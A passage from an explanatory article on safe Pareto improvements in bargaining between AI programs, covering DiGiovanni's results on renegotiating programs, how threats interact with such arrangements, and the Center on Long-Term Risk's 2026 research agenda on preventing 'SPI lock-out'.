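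DiGiovanni illustrates this problem with an AI that is confident its opponent will back down. The AI declines to take part because it expects the opponent to demand more once a clash becomes less damaging. The opponent could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure, but this promise is hard to verify because someone would have to work out how the opponent would have behaved if it had believed the other side was not taking part. That is another counterfactual about what an algorithm would do.

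The same problem is particularly serious for threats. Suppose the baron and the countess agree that if he threatens her and she refuses, he will keep quiet and she will burn money worth 10 to her. The result of a clash improves from (−100, −100) to (0, −10). But he now loses nothing if a threat fails, so he has a reason to threaten her whenever there is any chance she will pay. The arrangement is safe for her only if he would have made the same threats without it.

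### When both sides would choose an improvement

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) ask when parties would adopt such improvements voluntarily. They study programs that can renegotiate. Each has a default way of responding to the other. If these defaults would lead to a wasteful result and both programs allow it, they move to an outcome that is better for both.

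The argument depends on three main assumptions:

1. Each party maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, which may differ from the other party's.
2. The parties act through programs that can read and respond to each other's code.
3. Roughly, each party believes that the other's program will not treat it worse because it is willing to renegotiate.

Under these conditions, each party prefers a program that renegotiates to one that doesn't. Under similar conditions, each is also willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff among Pareto-efficient outcomes. This guarantees both parties at least those payoffs, even if they haven't agreed in advance on a particular improvement. The paper also proves that renegotiation doesn't guarantee them anything more.

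In the division of $12, the efficient outcomes range from ($12, $0) to ($6, $6), so the first agent is guaranteed $6 and the second nothing. This guarantee rules out the fight but does not give the second agent even the $4 that the first considers fair. For the baron and the countess, the efficient outcomes range from (0, 0) to (10, −10), so he is guaranteed at least 0 and she is guaranteed at least −10. She no longer risks losing 100, but she is not guaranteed the 0 she would have had if he had left her alone.

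The third assumption excludes the behaviour that a target has most reason to fear. An extorter might read the countess's code and threaten her only because she is willing to renegotiate. She could then lose up to 10, whereas she would have lost nothing with a program that simply refused. The theorem is therefore most useful where the parties would have made incompatible demands anyway, and less useful where the prospect of a clash with small losses attracts the threat.

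The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda emphasises that all parties benefit if they all carry out some safe Pareto improvement, but they may not each want to attempt the same one. It cites the 2024 paper for conditions under which they would. Its second part covers what could cause "SPI lock-out", in which parties lose the opportunity to use these improvements, and how to prevent it. The organisation plans to use the findings to argue for keeping that opportunity open.

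The timing matters because an agent that has irrevocably committed to fight can't agree to a less damaging alternative later. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni favoured leaving most decisions about bargaining strategy to more capable future AI systems, while putting robust safeguards of this kind in place before it was too late. He has also suggested that work on making cooperative commitments credible may need to start early, because the other side must be able to verify them before it makes its own commitment.
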